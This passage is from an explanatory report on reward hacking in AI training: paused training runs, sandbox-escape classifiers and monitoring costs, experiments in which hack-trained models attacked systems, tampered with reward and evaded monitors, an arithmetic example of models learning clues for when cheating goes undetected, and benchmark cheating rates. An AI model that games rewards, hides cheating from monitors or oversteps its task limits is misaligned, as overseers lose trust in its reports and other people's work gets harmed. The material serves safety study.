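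According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems where models run code. For evaluations, it built a classifier that detects attempts to break out of the sandbox, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The RL version had to work differently to avoid encouraging the model to evade the classifier. For example, ending an episode without a reward would act as a penalty and favour attempts that the classifier missed.

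OpenAI's new monitoring also uses computation for as long as it runs. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. At that rate, monitoring ten weeks of generation takes as much computation as two weeks of generation, so over a long project the monitoring could use more computation than was lost to the pause.

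Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, calls the companies' pauses a good first step but says that serious preventative controls still seem to be missing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

### Why Anthropic thinks the repairs are worth it

Anthropic repairs environments mainly because it has found that those which allow cheating, or which a model can solve only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour in general. Two of its experiments support this. Hacked environments also waste computation, because the model learns a trick instead of a skill.

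Anthropic published the first of these studies in November 2025. Researchers taught a pretrained model about several hacks, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with RL on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs where those hacks worked. The model learned to hack. It also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with malicious users and attempt to sabotage code, none of which the reward was designed to encourage.

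Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts only partly solved the problem. The model then behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Three measures were effective:

- preventing the model from hacking in the first place
- making the safety training more varied
- inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which here meant adding a single line to the system prompt that presented hacking as acceptable, reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. The damage therefore depended largely on whether the model understood hacking to be permitted. Training on hacks that went against the developers' wishes also reinforced a general willingness to misbehave, much more than training on permitted hacks did.

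Inoculation prompting is therefore a useful backup, but it doesn't make training more efficient, because a model that hacks in 99% of its attempts learns very little about programming from them, even when the prompt permits hacking. Repairing the environment addresses this inefficiency as well as the problem that inoculation prompting targets.

Anthropic reports that small changes to its production training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. In the risk update, it is cautious about applying these results to newer models because the 2025 study used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Mythos Preview is much more capable.

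### A model trained on 80 hackable environments

The second experiment, from August 2026, used a larger model and more kinds of task. Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus series on 80 real environments, and the model learned to hack. Models had hacked some of these environments in at least one earlier production run, and reviewers had found loopholes in the others.

The researchers then tested the model in simulations, some based on that summer's incidents. Another language model produced the results of every tool call, so no real system was at risk. When the model expected a grader to reward the outcome, it would attack computer systems, tamper with its own reward, evade safety monitoring and give dangerous advice. The version before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same simulations, and none of the released models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly.

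The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misbehaviour would earn a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current episode. Ordinary behavioural audits gave little indication of a problem, so a developer who relied on them could have released the model. The most revealing tests combined a visible grader with a task that was hard to complete honestly. When a task was impossible, the model's hacking rate rose from 37% to 97%.

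This pattern fits reward seeking better than a general tendency to cause harm. It also resembles the behavior of the late version of o3 in the previous section, which kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. The 2025 model seems to have been misaligned more broadly, but it is unclear why, because the two experiments used different models and environments.

Anthropic concludes that a large amount of reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take long sequences of harmful actions to complete a task. The comparison with the earlier version of the same model supports this well. Anthropic also thinks its repairs in the spring are a major reason its released models are unlikely to do this, but the evidence is weaker because nobody trained a production model without the repairs for comparison, and the released models differ from the experimental one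 in many other ways.

The experiment also doesn't show how the harm depends on the share of hackable environments. All 80 of its environments had known loopholes, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over 10% of its production mix, for several kinds of fault. The harm might grow in proportion to the hackable share or appear only above some level. Runs with 1%, 5% and 20% hackable environments would help to distinguish these possibilities and show how much repair work is worth doing.

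Anthropic also found that environments designed to teach aligned behaviour can substantially reduce both hacking and reward seeking. It doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause of the summer's incidents. According to its preliminary analysis, the models had been told that they had no internet access, and they may have explained away evidence that the systems they reached were real.

### Can developers repair enough environments?

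AI researchers and commentators disagree about how much repairing tasks can achieve. Sceptics argue that developers will never find every loophole, because a large run uses so many rollouts that the model will eventually try almost any trick it can think of, and a more capable model can think of more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that more capable models could find unforeseen ways to cheat or put more effort into concealing their cheating.

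Training can still reinforce cheating after developers repair most of the environments that have loopholes. Suppose 10% of environments have a loophole and developers repair 90% of those, so that 1% of the mix is still hackable. If each step uses 25,000 rollouts, as in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 run, about 250 of them take place in a hackable environment, and one successful cheat among those is enough for the update to reinforce it.

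The sceptics add that models don't learn cheating as a separate category, because a clever solution and an exploit both raise the reward. A model that generalises well may apply what it learned from one loophole to others that look quite different. They argue that removing the obvious loopholes therefore mostly leaves the ones that are hardest for people to recognise.

Others reply that developers can leave some loopholes in place if they catch cheating often enough that it earns less reward on average than honest work. A monitor could investigate suspicious episodes, return to environments where models had cheated before, and set traps. If a model can't tell where it would get away with cheating, it should learn not to cheat.

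The argument depends on that last condition. Suppose an undetected cheat earns 1, a caught cheat earns −1, and cheating goes undetected in 10% of environments. A model that cheats everywhere earns

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$$

on average, so even an honest failure with a reward of 0 is better. Now suppose that some clue, such as an unusual file layout, appears in 80% of the weakly guarded environments and in 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 environments, 80 weakly guarded ones and 45 well-guarded ones contain the clue. A model that cheats only when it sees the clue earns

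$$(80 - 45)/125 = 0.28$$

on average in those 125 environments. There, cheating pays on any task that the model solves honestly less than 28% of the time. RL is a good method for finding such clues, and more capable models should find subtler ones. The monitor would have to keep changing so that no clue stayed reliable for long.

Deterrence also requires including the monitor in the reward, which Anthropic avoids because a model may learn to hide its cheating. A developer could reduce this risk, but not remove it, by penalizing only cheats that a program can verify with certainty, such as a changed test file, and using the less reliable monitors only to find faulty environments.

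A model that stays honest because it expects to be caught may also cheat once it thinks nobody is checking. Real users often can't verify an agent's work, so they might encounter more cheating than the monitors detected in training. The behaviour of the model trained on 80 hackable environments depended strongly on whether a grader was present, although there the grader encouraged misbehaviour instead of preventing it.

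In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on groups of agents that share their work. The experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, and varied what each agent could see of its teammates' submissions.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, in the first round | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
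| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then an empty record | 70% |

In experiments that changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied it even when the label marked it as rejected, so knowing that a cheat had been caught didn't reliably deter them. These agents only read about the rejection, and no update to their weights penalised them for cheating, so the results are better evidence about showing agents the record of past cheats than about penalties in RL. They are still a warning for developers who train several agents together, because one agent's exploit can become an example for the rest. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

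### How often released models cheat

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI's use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply that a model meant to deceive anyone.

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December. Its benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free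 up space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The table shows the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
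|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places among the 20 that Gray Swan tested. Both companies had worked on monitoring and training quality for much of the year, but the ranking can't show which of their measures helped, or whether something else explains the difference. The results also don't show that cheating has declined since July, because the AI Security Institute used different tasks.

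Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train on them. A capable model might still recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in everyday use. If even the lowest rate, 0.8%, also applied to everyday use, an agent that completed 1,000 tasks a day would cheat on about eight.
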